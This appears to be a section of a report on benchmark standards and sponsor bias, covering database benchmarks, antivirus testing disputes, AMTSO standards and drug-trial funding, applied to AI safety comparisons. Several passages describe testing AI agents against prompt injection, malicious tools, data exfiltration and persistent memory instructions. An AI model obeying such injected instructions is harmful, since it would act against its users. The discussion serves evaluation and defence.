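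The council responded with Clause 0.2, which took effect in June 1994 and prohibits anything whose primary purpose is to improve a TPC score "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications". Oracle chose not to test its feature against the clause and withdrew all the affected results by October. The TPC never ruled on whether the feature was a benchmark special. The withdrawal suggests that Oracle expected to lose, but it may simply have wanted to end the argument over a benchmark that was nearing retirement.

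Applying the clause requires someone to judge purpose and usefulness in each case. The clause hasn't ended suspicion. In 2008 DeWitt and Levine, both by then at Microsoft, wrote that rumours of specials were still commonplace. They blamed the simplicity of TPC-A and TPC-B, which made it easy to build a feature for the one transaction in the test. The council launched a more varied benchmark, TPC-C, in 1992 and retired the two older ones in 1995.

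### What an audited score leaves out

An auditor confirms that a vendor reached a score within the rules, but customers almost never reach it. Gray joked in 1991 that a salesperson's figure was a guarantee that the product would never exceed it. DeWitt and Levine weren't sure whether customers fell short because of specials or because vendors were better at tuning.

Benchmark scores also improved more than the products did. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second and the highest was 3,692, about 112 times as fast. Shanley attributed the increase partly to better hardware and software, but also to a poorly tuned first result and to vendors learning from each other how to score well on the benchmark. Meanwhile, the largest vendors neglected complex queries, which TPC-A and TPC-B didn't test. DeWitt and Levine say this allowed Teradata, which specialised in them, to dominate the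 market for very large data warehouses.

A speed test also has to check that the answers are right, since a database can run faster by skipping safeguards against errors. Gray wrote rules requiring each system to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other and to recover its data after a failure. The recovery tests exposed many bugs, even in mature products. After TPC-C came out, one vendor repeatedly argued for a weaker rule on interference. Gray cancelled other plans and flew to a 1993 meeting to argue that the weaker rule allowed incorrect results, and he won the argument.

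Researchers with no product to sell can mislead too. *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues, 2018) describes ways a tester can favour one database over another, by accident or on purpose. In its main example, a paper at a leading conference compared the authors' prototype with Hyper, a full database, on a single query that sorts records into groups and adds them up. The prototype's code already contained the number of groups and a fixed method for assigning records to them. Hyper had to handle any data and any query, so the prototype had an advantage that no customer could use, and was in effect a benchmark special even though no sponsor had asked for one.

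Their slides suggest that this happens because a chart showing "our system" as fast and "their system" as slow helps companies sell products and academics get papers accepted.

Some differences come from the test's conditions. A FOSDEM talk on database benchmarks warns about "cold" and "hot" runs. On a hot run, the database has recently done the same work and may still have the data in memory. A tester who gives one product a hot run and its rival a cold one could report a large gap between two equally fast products. emptysqua.re's *Let's Not Waste Time on Excessive Benchmarking* cites research in which a seemingly irrelevant detail, either the order of linking a program's files or the size of its environment variables, was enough to reverse a conclusion.

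### Databricks and Snowflake

In November 2021 two data companies argued over a benchmark result that followed the TPC's rules and a comparison that was not bound by them. Databricks announced a record using a 100-terabyte database on TPC-DS, a benchmark for analysing large amounts of data. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021) reported that the audited score was 2.2 times the previous record, held by the Chinese company Alibaba.

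Databricks cared more about its rivalry with Snowflake than with Alibaba, and it also publicised an outside study, which it had sponsored, comparing its product with Snowflake's. Databricks was 2.5 times faster according to Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks’ Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity*, while Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* gives 2.7 times faster and 12 times better value. The audit covered only Databricks' own system, but a reader who saw both announcements could easily have thought it covered the comparison too.

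Snowflake ran the test on its own product, disputed the study and accused Databricks of lacking integrity. Databricks stood by its figures. The TPC couldn't settle the dispute because it judges only official results, and this comparison wasn't one. An audited Snowflake score on the same test would have been much better evidence, but the TPC can't make a company take part.

The quarrel did change some licences. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced that the company was removing its clause and called on others to follow. According to Small Datum (2021), a database engineer's blog, under the replacement "DeWitt Embrace" clause, anyone who publishes results for Databricks' product agrees to let Databricks publish results for theirs. Snowflake also changed its terms, and SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*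 announced a similar reciprocal clause.

A reciprocal clause doesn't burden a university, which has no product to test, and it discourages a vendor from criticising rivals' products while its own licence forbids benchmarks. It doesn't make the published tests fairer. Small Datum expected many misleading benchmarks without DeWitt clauses but thought the benefits outweighed them. The blog Curated SQL (2021) preferred an open dispute between Databricks and Snowflake, in which both companies published their methods and urged readers to try the tests themselves.

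Not every vendor accepted common rules. Luu, in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, writes that Oracle still forbids published benchmarks and that similar clauses have spread to other kinds of software. But comparisons that name the AI models tested, such as Cisco's and Anthropic's, are common, which suggests that AI companies either don't usually forbid published benchmarks or don't enforce the ban. AI companies' restrictions on safety research are a more serious obstacle, because testers who can't attack a product have no results to publish.

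### How far the analogy with AI safety holds

Database vendors agreed on a unit of speed partly because of the benchmark rules. "Transactions per second" had no fixed meaning until the TPC specified the size of the database, the response time and the work in each transaction. The lack of an agreed unit in AI safety therefore doesn't rule out similar rules, although safety is harder to measure than database speed. A bank that needs 500 transactions per second can look for a product that exceeds that rate, but no buyer knows how many attacks of each kind to expect.

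A deeper difference is that database benchmarks have no adversary. Bank customers don't search for deposits that a database handles badly, so the TPC could publish its entire test. Tuning a product for the test often helped customers too. Sybase, for example, let programmers store a whole transaction inside the database, which replaced four exchanges of messages with one, and its competitors had to copy the feature. If Trajectory Labs published its 72 attacks, OpenAI and Anthropic could train their models to resist all of them, but an attacker would only need to write a new one.

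## How did antivirus testing get its standards, and did they work?

Antivirus testing got its standards after a series of public disputes about altered products, doubtful malware samples and incomplete tests. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit body of vendors and testing labs founded in 2008, approved its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* in May 2018. The standard has made the methods and funding of tests more transparent. It is much less clear that it has made the results more accurate, and AMTSO doesn't promise that it will.

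Antivirus testing is the closest precedent for AI safety comparisons because, unlike the TPC's database tests, it involves an attacker. Malware authors change their programs every day to get past antivirus products. Few buyers can safely run live malware, so most depend on testing labs, which need income. *Testing of Dynamic Detection* (2007), a paper from the German lab AV-TEST, lists antivirus vendors among the parties that commission tests.

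### Qihoo 360 and the product its users didn't have

On 30 April 2015 three leading labs, AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin, accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of sending them a different configuration from the one its users had. According to the labs' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every version Qihoo submitted had an engine from the Romanian firm Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Customers had the opposite by default. The labs said this gave users "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false alarms, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

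The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* reported that another Chinese company, Tencent, lost its rankings too.

Qihoo denied cheating. In a statement quoted on the website MQL5, it said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product. In Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, the company argued that all Chinese antivirus firms adjust their software for Western labs because Western users behave differently online. But Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* quotes the labs as saying that Qihoo confirmed the difference in configuration only "after several requests". Even if Qihoo had told the labs at the start, the published scores would still have misled readers about the default product.

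Qihoo then announced that it would stop taking part in the three labs' tests, as South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported, but AV-TEST was listing results for its products again by August. In October 2017, AV-TEST tested two configurations of Qihoo's product side by side. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* shows that the product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and another firm, Avira. The speed and usability scores were identical. These are later versions, so the figures don't measure the gap in 2015, but they show how much one setting can matter. Publishing both scores also helped buyers more than a ban would have, because it told them which setting to change.

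### Cylance's malware samples

Cylance, an American company whose antivirus product relied on machine learning, caused a different argument in 2016 and 2017. Ars Technica reported in April 2017 that Cylance had given a potential customer 48 files for comparing antivirus products. Cylance's product flagged all of them, and its rivals missed some. The customer's engineer examined the files and found that several weren't working malware.

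A few bad samples can greatly change a comparison. Suppose 7 of the 48 files in a malware test are harmless. A rival product that catches all 41 real threats and ignores the 7 harmless files scores 41/48, or 85%, because the test counts those 7 correct decisions as failures. A worse product that flags every file scores 100%.

Cylance said in its defence that it had repackaged known malware to make it look new, as criminals routinely do. Testing with old, unaltered files would have favoured rivals that recognise malware from a list. That is a fair reason to alter the samples, but it doesn't justify including harmless files. The dispute seems to have ended without a formal ruling.

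AMTSO's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2019) forbids testers from creating new malware, mainly because it could escape and harm the public. Repackaging old malware comes close to creating new malware. AMTSO's standard also requires the tester to disclose when a sponsor has supplied or selected the samples. But that rule wouldn't have helped Cylance's potential customer, because AMTSO checks only tests whose results are public. Many AI buyers are in the same position when a vendor offers to supply the attacks for a private trial.

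### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

CrowdStrike, a security company, hired the Texas testing firm NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. After a few rounds, NSS Labs said it would also include Falcon in a public comparison. CrowdStrike refused to take part and sued on 10 February 2017. It asked the US District Court for the District of Delaware to stop NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's software in any public test and from publishing anything about the company (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, 2017).

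On 13 February the judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017). CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, came 12th out of 13 and received a "caution" rating. Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails* reported that NSS Labs charged $2,500 for the full comparison, and that Cylance, which came third, issued a press release about its "recommended" rating.

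CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called NSS Labs' work "bad tests, bad data and bad results" in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results*. He also objected that NSS Labs was a business that made money from its reports. NSS Labs' chief executive, Vikram Phatak, said he disagreed with this description and was disappointed by it. NSS Labs didn't charge vendors to enter its group tests, so selling reports at least made it less dependent on the companies it ranked.

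CrowdStrike's objections to the test had some merit. TechTarget reported that under a later settlement, NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised. Falcon might not have done well in a complete test, but the case shows the risk of testing a product against its maker's wishes, because a vendor that stays out can't easily correct mistakes in the set-up.

### How the AMTSO standard works

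In May 2017, three months after the CrowdStrike lawsuit, AMTSO's members approved draft standards. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, attributed the need for them to "several recent controversies in published tests". The final rules are meant to prevent such disputes by requiring testers and vendors to communicate throughout a test. AMTSO now uses version 1.3, but the steps below come from version 1.2, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019).

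| Step | What the standard requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The tester describes the threats, products, settings, scoring and sources of samples | The tester can keep the samples secret |
| Notice | All vendors hear at about the same time, between five business days and two months before the start | The tester can include a vendor that asks to be left out |
| Participation | Any tested vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge, in return for disclosures about its product | Vendors can decline and avoid making the disclosures |
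| Configuration | Participants can check that the tester set up their product correctly | Other vendors have no right to check |
| Disputes | The plan states whether vendors can see results early and challenge them | The tester can offer this only to paying clients |
| Disclosure | The report covers funding, conflicts of interest and other services the tester sells to vendors | The tester doesn't have to state how much anyone paid |
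| Comment | Participants can post comments on AMTSO's website, and the tester can reply once to each | Other vendors can only explain why they declined to participate |
| Compliance check | AMTSO decides whether the finished test followed the standard | A compliant test can still be inaccurate |

The participant's disclosures directly address the Qihoo problem. AMTSO calls a version made to do especially well in tests, and not given to ordinary users, a "golden sample". Participants must declare any unusual difference between the tested product and the one customers get. They must also declare any feature that interferes with accurate testing, such as code that treats files differently in folders testers are known to use. But they can ask the tester to keep some of this confidential, so readers may not learn about every difference disclosed to the tester.

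Testers also have duties during the test. If a product's detection rate drops from 90% one month to 0% the next, the tester must contact the vendor and look for a fault instead of just publishing the result. Testers must not misconfigure a product, switch off features without saying so in the plan, or let only some vendors see the samples early.

The rule on disputes is weaker. Suppose two products each stop 95 of 100 attacks, but the tester wrongly records five extra misses for each. If only one vendor has paid for the right to challenge results and gets its errors corrected, the published scores will be 95 and 90. AMTSO requires the tester to state clearly beside the scores which vendors took part in disputes and whether others were excluded. That would give a careful reader reason to distrust the five-point gap, but it wouldn't help a buyer who sees only the ranking.

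AMTSO also promises to publicly defend compliant tests against accusations of improper behaviour. This reassures testers who fear an angry vendor, but it gives AMTSO a reason not to find fault with a test it has approved.

### Do vendors control the rules?

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US antitrust law. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019), NSS Labs argued that the standard made cheating easier because advance notice let vendors tailor their products to the threats in the test. It also alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott any lab that ignored the standard, and that their licences banned comparative tests, much as a DeWitt clause does.

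The best evidence for a boycott was an email that Mark Kennedy of Symantec sent three days before AMTSO approved the standard. According to the complaint, he wrote that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that didn't follow it. A lab can't easily refuse a nominally voluntary standard if its largest customers insist on it.

AMTSO replied that it had only held a vote on a voluntary standard, which left testers free to choose their own methods. It did not hire testing firms, so it could not have withheld business from NSS Labs. TechTarget also quotes AMTSO's reason for showing vendors the test plan, which is that they can point out "potential issues with the test design".

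The US Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 without taking NSS Labs' side on the boycott. AMTSO had claimed the partial protection from antitrust law that Congress gives to standards bodies, and the department wanted the court to demand evidence that AMTSO qualified. To qualify, a body must balance the interests of different groups, but AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) warned that a 70% majority doesn't prove consensus if one group holds most of the votes.

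The court dismissed the claims in August but let NSS Labs revise them. It found no facts connecting AMTSO or ESET to a boycott, and ESET had voted against the standard. Symantec hadn't contested the conspiracy allegations at that stage, but the court also found that NSS Labs had failed to show harm to the market, as TechTarget reported. NSS Labs filed a revised complaint in October and dropped the case on 3 December. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), noted that NSS Labs' reply to a new motion to dismiss was due the next day.

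NSS Labs (2019) gave a different explanation, saying that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" over the previous year and that vendors were working better with testers. Both explanations could be true. The case ended early, so no court decided whether advance notice helps vendors cheat.

The membership of the group that wrote the standard supports the Justice Department's concern. Of the 15 people listed for the 2019 version, ten worked for security vendors and two for testing labs. The critics weren't excluded, since NSS Labs and Cylance had both contributed people to earlier versions, but the vendors could outvote the testers whenever they agreed with each other.

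AMTSO answers this criticism too, saying that good standards need views from "a variety of independent individuals and organizations", and academics and reviewers can join as well as companies. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes that vendors also outnumber testers in the market, so an open membership would have more of them. That explains the imbalance but doesn't correct it. Giving testers and vendors equal numbers of votes would be a better answer, and giving buyers some votes too would be better still.

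Both sides of the argument over advance notice are partly right. Notice lets an honest vendor fix a faulty set-up, which might have prevented the CrowdStrike dispute, but it also lets a dishonest one prepare a golden sample, even though the standard forbids changes designed to influence a test. AMTSO's newer scheme for certifying the detection engines used by multi-scanning services reduces this risk by requiring an initial test and then two unannounced audits during the year. A vendor could still prepare for the first test, but it would have to keep its special version running all year to pass the audits.

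### Has the standard worked?

The standard has made some tests easier to examine. For example, AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) gives the exact version of each product tested, the dates for notice and comments, and the result of the compliance check. Readers of the 2017 Falcon ranking had no comparable public record.

Vendor take-up is weaker. The MRG Effitas test covered eight products, but only Avast and Avira became participants, and Gen Digital owns both. The other six vendors, including Microsoft, ESET and Symantec, made no formal promise under the standard that the tester had the same product as their customers. They may have worked with the lab in other ways, and one test isn't enough to establish how common non-participation is. But AMTSO still confirmed that the test was compliant, so buyers can't assume that every vendor in a compliant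 test has made that promise.

No published study seems to compare the accuracy of tests before and after 2018, so the case for the standard rests on its design and on the disputes it might have prevented.

### AMTSO's draft for AI agents

AMTSO is now adapting its approach to AI. Its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (18 June 2026) covers products that claim to protect AI agents from attack, for example by scanning web pages for hidden instructions, blocking dangerous tool calls or stopping an agent from sending out private data. The draft covers both separate security products and protections built into an agent, so it would probably cover Claude Code's auto mode.

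The draft lists five ways in which an attack can reach an agent or do harm:

- Direct requests, such as a user trying to override the agent's rules
- Indirect prompt injection
- Malicious tools and extensions, including ones that become harmful after the user has come to trust them
- Harmful actions by the agent, such as sending data to a thief
- Instructions that stay in the agent's memory or pass from one agent to another

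AMTSO's draft leaves out attacks on a model's training, as well as a model's alignment, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks when these are properties of the model alone. These exclusions make sense for an organisation that tests security products, but they mean that a buyer can't use the draft to judge whether Claude or GPT is the safer model. The 14 named contributors come mostly from security vendors and testing firms, and none is listed as working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

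AMTSO tells testers not to credit a security product for attacks that the model refuses by itself. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks. The model refuses 80, and the product stops 15 of the other 20. A vendor might advertise that 95% of attacks failed, which is true of the model and product together, but the product stopped 75% of the attacks the model didn't refuse. With a weaker model that refused only 20 attacks, the same 75% rate would let 20 attacks through instead of five.

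Under a related rule, a test case normally counts only if the attack can succeed when the product is switched off. Probably no more than two of the 72 Trajectory Labs scenarios would have counted as tests of auto mode, compared with at least 14 for Codex's Auto-review. The rule would have removed most of the evidence that Claude's underlying models were harder to hijack, so it suits a test of safeguards much better than a comparison of whole agents.

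AMTSO's draft also addresses several problems that have affected AI comparisons. Under the draft, testers should repeat attacks and report the spread of results, publish a rate for each category, and report false alarms separately. If vendors supply attacks, no single vendor's attacks should dominate the test, and the report should give their source if possible. Disclosing the source would have exposed a sample set like Cylance's, and the rule about switching off the product would have removed the harmless files from it.

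The draft has no detailed appeals process, but it calls for testers to keep prompts, logs and records of tool calls long enough for vendors to review the results and dispute them. These records matter more for AI than for ordinary malware because an agent may behave differently the next time, so repeating the attack can't settle a dispute. AMTSO has also left the weighting of severe attacks for a future version, so a test could count a leaked password the same as a minor policy breach.

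### SecureIQLab's AI security test

SecureIQLab, a testing firm in Texas, had already published a test plan under AMTSO's existing standard. The plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), is dated 4 March and covers products that check what passes in both directions between users and a language model. The firm considered 18 of these products, including Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, Google's Model Armor and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. It planned to publish the results on 20 July, but they don't seem to be public.

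The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight test what users send to the model, 13 test what the model sends back, and three test the documents it retrieves. The remaining eight check for false alarms, for example by asking the model to summarise a training document that discusses prompt injection. Each product runs with its vendor's recommended default settings, which avoids a golden sample as long as customers get the same defaults.

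SecureIQLab's plan leaves out model training and separate firewalls for AI agents, the kind of product at the centre of AMTSO's draft. One scenario tests whether a manipulated model can trigger an unsafe plugin, but the plan doesn't try to test a full agent system. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a product protects a coding agent well. The plan also has no separate result for attacks that the model itself refuses, so a strong model could make a weak product look better.

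The scoring rewards products for keeping records as well as for stopping attacks:

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and records it | 100% |
| Blocks the attack without a useful record | 75% |
| Records the attack but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

This can put the less protective product ahead. Suppose Product A blocks 60% of attacks but records none, so it scores 0.60 × 75 = 45%. Product B blocks 30% but records every attack, so it scores 30 + 0.70 × 25 = 47.5%. A company with staff who watch the records all day might prefer B, but a small firm with no security team would be much safer with A. SecureIQLab says it weights scenarios by risk and relevance to businesses, but the plan doesn't give the weights.

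SecureIQLab says it paid for its 2026 test of cloud firewalls itself and that nobody commissioned it. But it sells vendors the right to use the results in marketing, and after the test SecureIQLab (2026) offered them reprints and badge licences. The winner's advertisement, Palo Alto Networks' *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door*, compared its score with the average firewall's. A lab that earns money this way needs some vendors to be happy with their scores, even if no vendor pays for the test beforehand.

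Before testing starts, vendors can comment on how SecureIQLab has set up their products. Afterwards, they receive their preliminary scores and have two weeks to dispute a result with evidence. If SecureIQLab confirms a configuration error, it retests the product. It applies any change in scoring to every vendor. SecureIQLab keeps the final say and won't change results after publication. That stops vendors from lobbying indefinitely for better scores, but it would also leave in place any serious mistake found later, like the one in NSS Labs' Falcon results.

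A vendor can also ask to withdraw, but only if its product is outside the test's scope or isn't yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results wouldn't serve the public interest. The vendor can ask until the dispute period ends, so it can do so after seeing a bad score. If SecureIQLab agrees, the report lists the product as "Tested, not published", so buyers at least know that a score exists and can ask the vendor for it.

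## How much does a sponsor's money change the findings?

In drug research, company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product about 1.3 times as often as other studies do. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI safety tests. Medicine has better evidence because companies have paid for many trials that compare one drug directly with another, and researchers have repeatedly counted how often the sponsor's drug did better.

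### Trials in which each maker's drug won

Olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine are rival drugs for schizophrenia. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared drugs of this kind, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. They hid the drugs' names and doses in 30 sponsored abstracts and asked two doctors, who didn't know who had paid for the trials, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%). If each abstract were equally likely to favour either drug, the chance of at least 27 favouring the sponsor's would be about 1 in 240,000.

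When different companies sponsored trials of the same two drugs, the overall conclusions often contradicted each other. One company might win every time because its drug is better, but two drugs can't each be better than the other, unless one works better and the other has milder side effects.

The 90% figure has weaknesses. The doctors' rating scale had no middle point, so they had to favor one drug even when the two were nearly tied. They rated the wording of abstracts, not the underlying data. They also rated no unsponsored trials, so the figure has no baseline.

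A predictable result can still be correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone and quetiapine did, and that risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did. At least for symptoms, two of the three claims in Heres and colleagues' title were right, and the third, that quetiapine beats olanzapine, was wrong.

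### Sponsored and unsponsored trials

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared treatments directly and had at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of them. About 82% of the company-funded trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 63% of the rest.

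Flacco and colleagues report this gap as an odds ratio of 2.8, but a favourable result was only 1.3 times as likely in the company-funded trials (82 ÷ 63), not nearly three times. The odds ratio is larger because odds are the number of favourable results divided by the number of unfavourable ones. The odds were about 4.6 to 1 for the company-funded trials (82 ÷ 18) and 1.7 to 1 for the others (63 ÷ 37), and the ratio of the two is 2.8 after adjusting for trial size and design.

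A well-known figure for statins, which lower cholesterol, needs the same care. UCSF's *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome* (2007) reported that, among 192 statin comparisons, trials that favoured the test drug were about 20 times more likely to have its maker's funding. That can't mean sponsored trials favoured the drug 20 times as often, because if even 10% of the other trials had favoured it, the sponsored figure would have to be 200%.

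The type of trial also affects how often results are favourable. A superiority trial tests whether a new drug is better, while a non-inferiority trial tests only whether it is no worse by more than a set margin. Of 57 company-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied that the non-inferiority design is very "safe" for anyone who uses it. Of their own 175 non-inferiority comparisons, 83% were favourable, with no important difference between funders. But the design doesn't explain the whole gap between company-funded and other trials. Flacco and colleagues' counts imply that about 75% of company-funded superiority trials were favourable, compared with about 60% of the others.

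The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored and unsponsored studies of drugs and medical devices.

| What the studies reported | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favoured the sponsor | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
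| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The row on harms is the closest to AI safety, but its estimate is the least certain. The interval runs from about a third less often to almost three times as often, so the review doesn't establish whether sponsorship affects findings about harm. The effect on findings about benefits is much better established.

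Smaller studies often can't answer the question either. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of other trials. Among trials that compared a biologic with another active treatment, the figures were 85% and 71%, but there were so few of these trials that the difference could easily be due to chance.

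### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Cochrane found that sponsored studies were about as well run as other studies on the usual measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which drug. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers have "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

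Heres and colleagues looked for them in the antipsychotic trials and found choices that a standard quality check would miss:

| Choice | How it could help the sponsor | A similar choice in an AI comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Some trials by rivals allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although doses above 8 mg add side effects and no benefit. Its maker's own trials used lower doses | Running the rival with poor settings |
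| Patients | Reports seldom said whether they had excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help | Using attacks that have already beaten the rival |
| Outcome | A company whose drug causes little weight gain can run a trial about weight gain | Testing only the threat category in which the sponsor's product is strongest |
| Margin | Two trials treated a drug as no worse if it had just over 60% of its rival's effect | Calling two products equally safe when one lets through many more attacks |
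| Reporting | One abstract gave details of a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did better, but few on the others | Putting the best mode in the headline and the rest in a footnote |

A sponsor can also avoid comparing its product with a rival's. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 trials by the 15 companies that had registered the most trials. In 67% of them, every treatment tested belonged to one company. If two rivals funded a trial together, each would have a reason to watch the other, but Flacco and colleagues found only three such trials.

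Two sponsors can report similar data and recommend different products. ProMarket describes a trial in which the maker of the antidepressant sertraline found it as effective as venlafaxine but recommended sertraline for its milder side effects. Venlafaxine's maker found venlafaxine significantly more effective. A doctor who read only one of these conclusions would probably have prescribed that sponsor's drug.

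### Leaning towards a client without meaning to

Heres and colleagues thought most of the choices they found were subtle and weren't meant to mislead. Research on financial auditors, who check a company's accounts for investors but are hired and paid by the company, offers an explanation. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that most auditors never notice the pressures that gradually build up on them to slant their conclusions. They called this "moral seduction", in contrast to the common view after Enron and WorldCom collapsed that a few dishonest accountants were to blame.

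A sponsor's money changes the findings through motivated reasoning, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Suppose a tester runs 720 attacks on each of two AI products and records 40 successes against each, including 10 recorded by mistake for each product. The client's result looks surprisingly bad, so the tester rechecks it and removes the 10 errors. The rival's result looks about right, so nobody rechecks it and its 10 errors remain. The published attack success rates are 4.2% for the client and 5.6% for the rival. The tester made only justified corrections and would honestly deny any bias.

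Moore and colleagues' paper presents a theory, supported mainly by accounting scandals and general research on judgement. They acknowledge the opposing view, that professional ethics restrain most people and that those with a stake often know the subject best. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) provides experimental support for the theory. It found that siding with an interested party changed people's private judgements as well as their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If they had simply been lying for a client, their private judgements would have been more accurate.

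The experiments don't show how strong the effect is in a professional testing firm, though a later field experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. If moral seduction is common among AI testers, a tester's sincere assurance of independence and good reputation for honesty are both weak evidence that the tester is independent.

### Do sponsors simply have better products?

Flacco and colleagues suggest two innocent explanations. A company may pay for a large trial only after smaller ones suggest that its drug will win. It may also run better trials, and a larger or more careful trial is more likely to detect a real advantage.

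Better trial quality seems to explain little of the link between funding and results. Company-funded trials were larger, with a median of 419 participants compared with 212 for non-profit ones, but size made no difference to the results once Flacco and colleagues allowed for funding and design. Good blinding should also make a drug look less impressive, because it keeps doctors' hopes from affecting their ratings. Quality can't explain why the same two drugs swap rankings when the sponsor changes.

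*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests whether sponsors get better results because they fund better drugs. It compares trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

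For example, in trials of paroxetine sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on a placebo (a dummy pill), a difference of 16 percentage points. In other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is the gap between those differences, or 14 points.

Across all the drugs, sponsorship increased a drug's measured advantage over the others in its trial by about 49%. It also raised the drug's chance of being the most effective in the trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%. Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors to test against. These choices partly explain why sponsored drugs do better, but they don't account for the 49%.

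This is the strongest study of the question, but companies didn't fund trials at random. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier than other trials of the same pair of drugs, and allowing for a drug's age reduced the effect by about a fifth. The result also comes mainly from antidepressants. The effect wasn't statistically significant for antipsychotics, the kind of drug that Heres and colleagues studied.

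The clearest way to separate bias from the other explanations would be to randomly assign comparisons to sponsored and neutral testers. A neutral tester could also repeat a sponsor's published comparison using the same products. If the sponsor's advantage came from having a better product, the neutral tester should find an advantage too.

### Publishing only the wins

A sponsor can produce a misleading record from fair tests by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose two products are equally safe and the sponsor runs five independent comparisons, each with an even chance of favouring its product. The chance that all five go against it is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so at least one will favour it about 97% of the time. The sponsor can then publish a favourable result and withhold the others.

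A reader can demand a statistically significant result, one that would favour the sponsor only 2.5% of the time if the products were equal. This helps, but it becomes less effective as the sponsor runs more tests:

| Comparisons run | Chance that at least one favours the sponsor | Chance that at least one does so significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% |
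| 10 | 99.9% | 22% |

The figures assume the comparisons are independent. Five tests that reuse the same attacks and harness would tend to agree, so the chance of at least one win would be between 50% and 97%.

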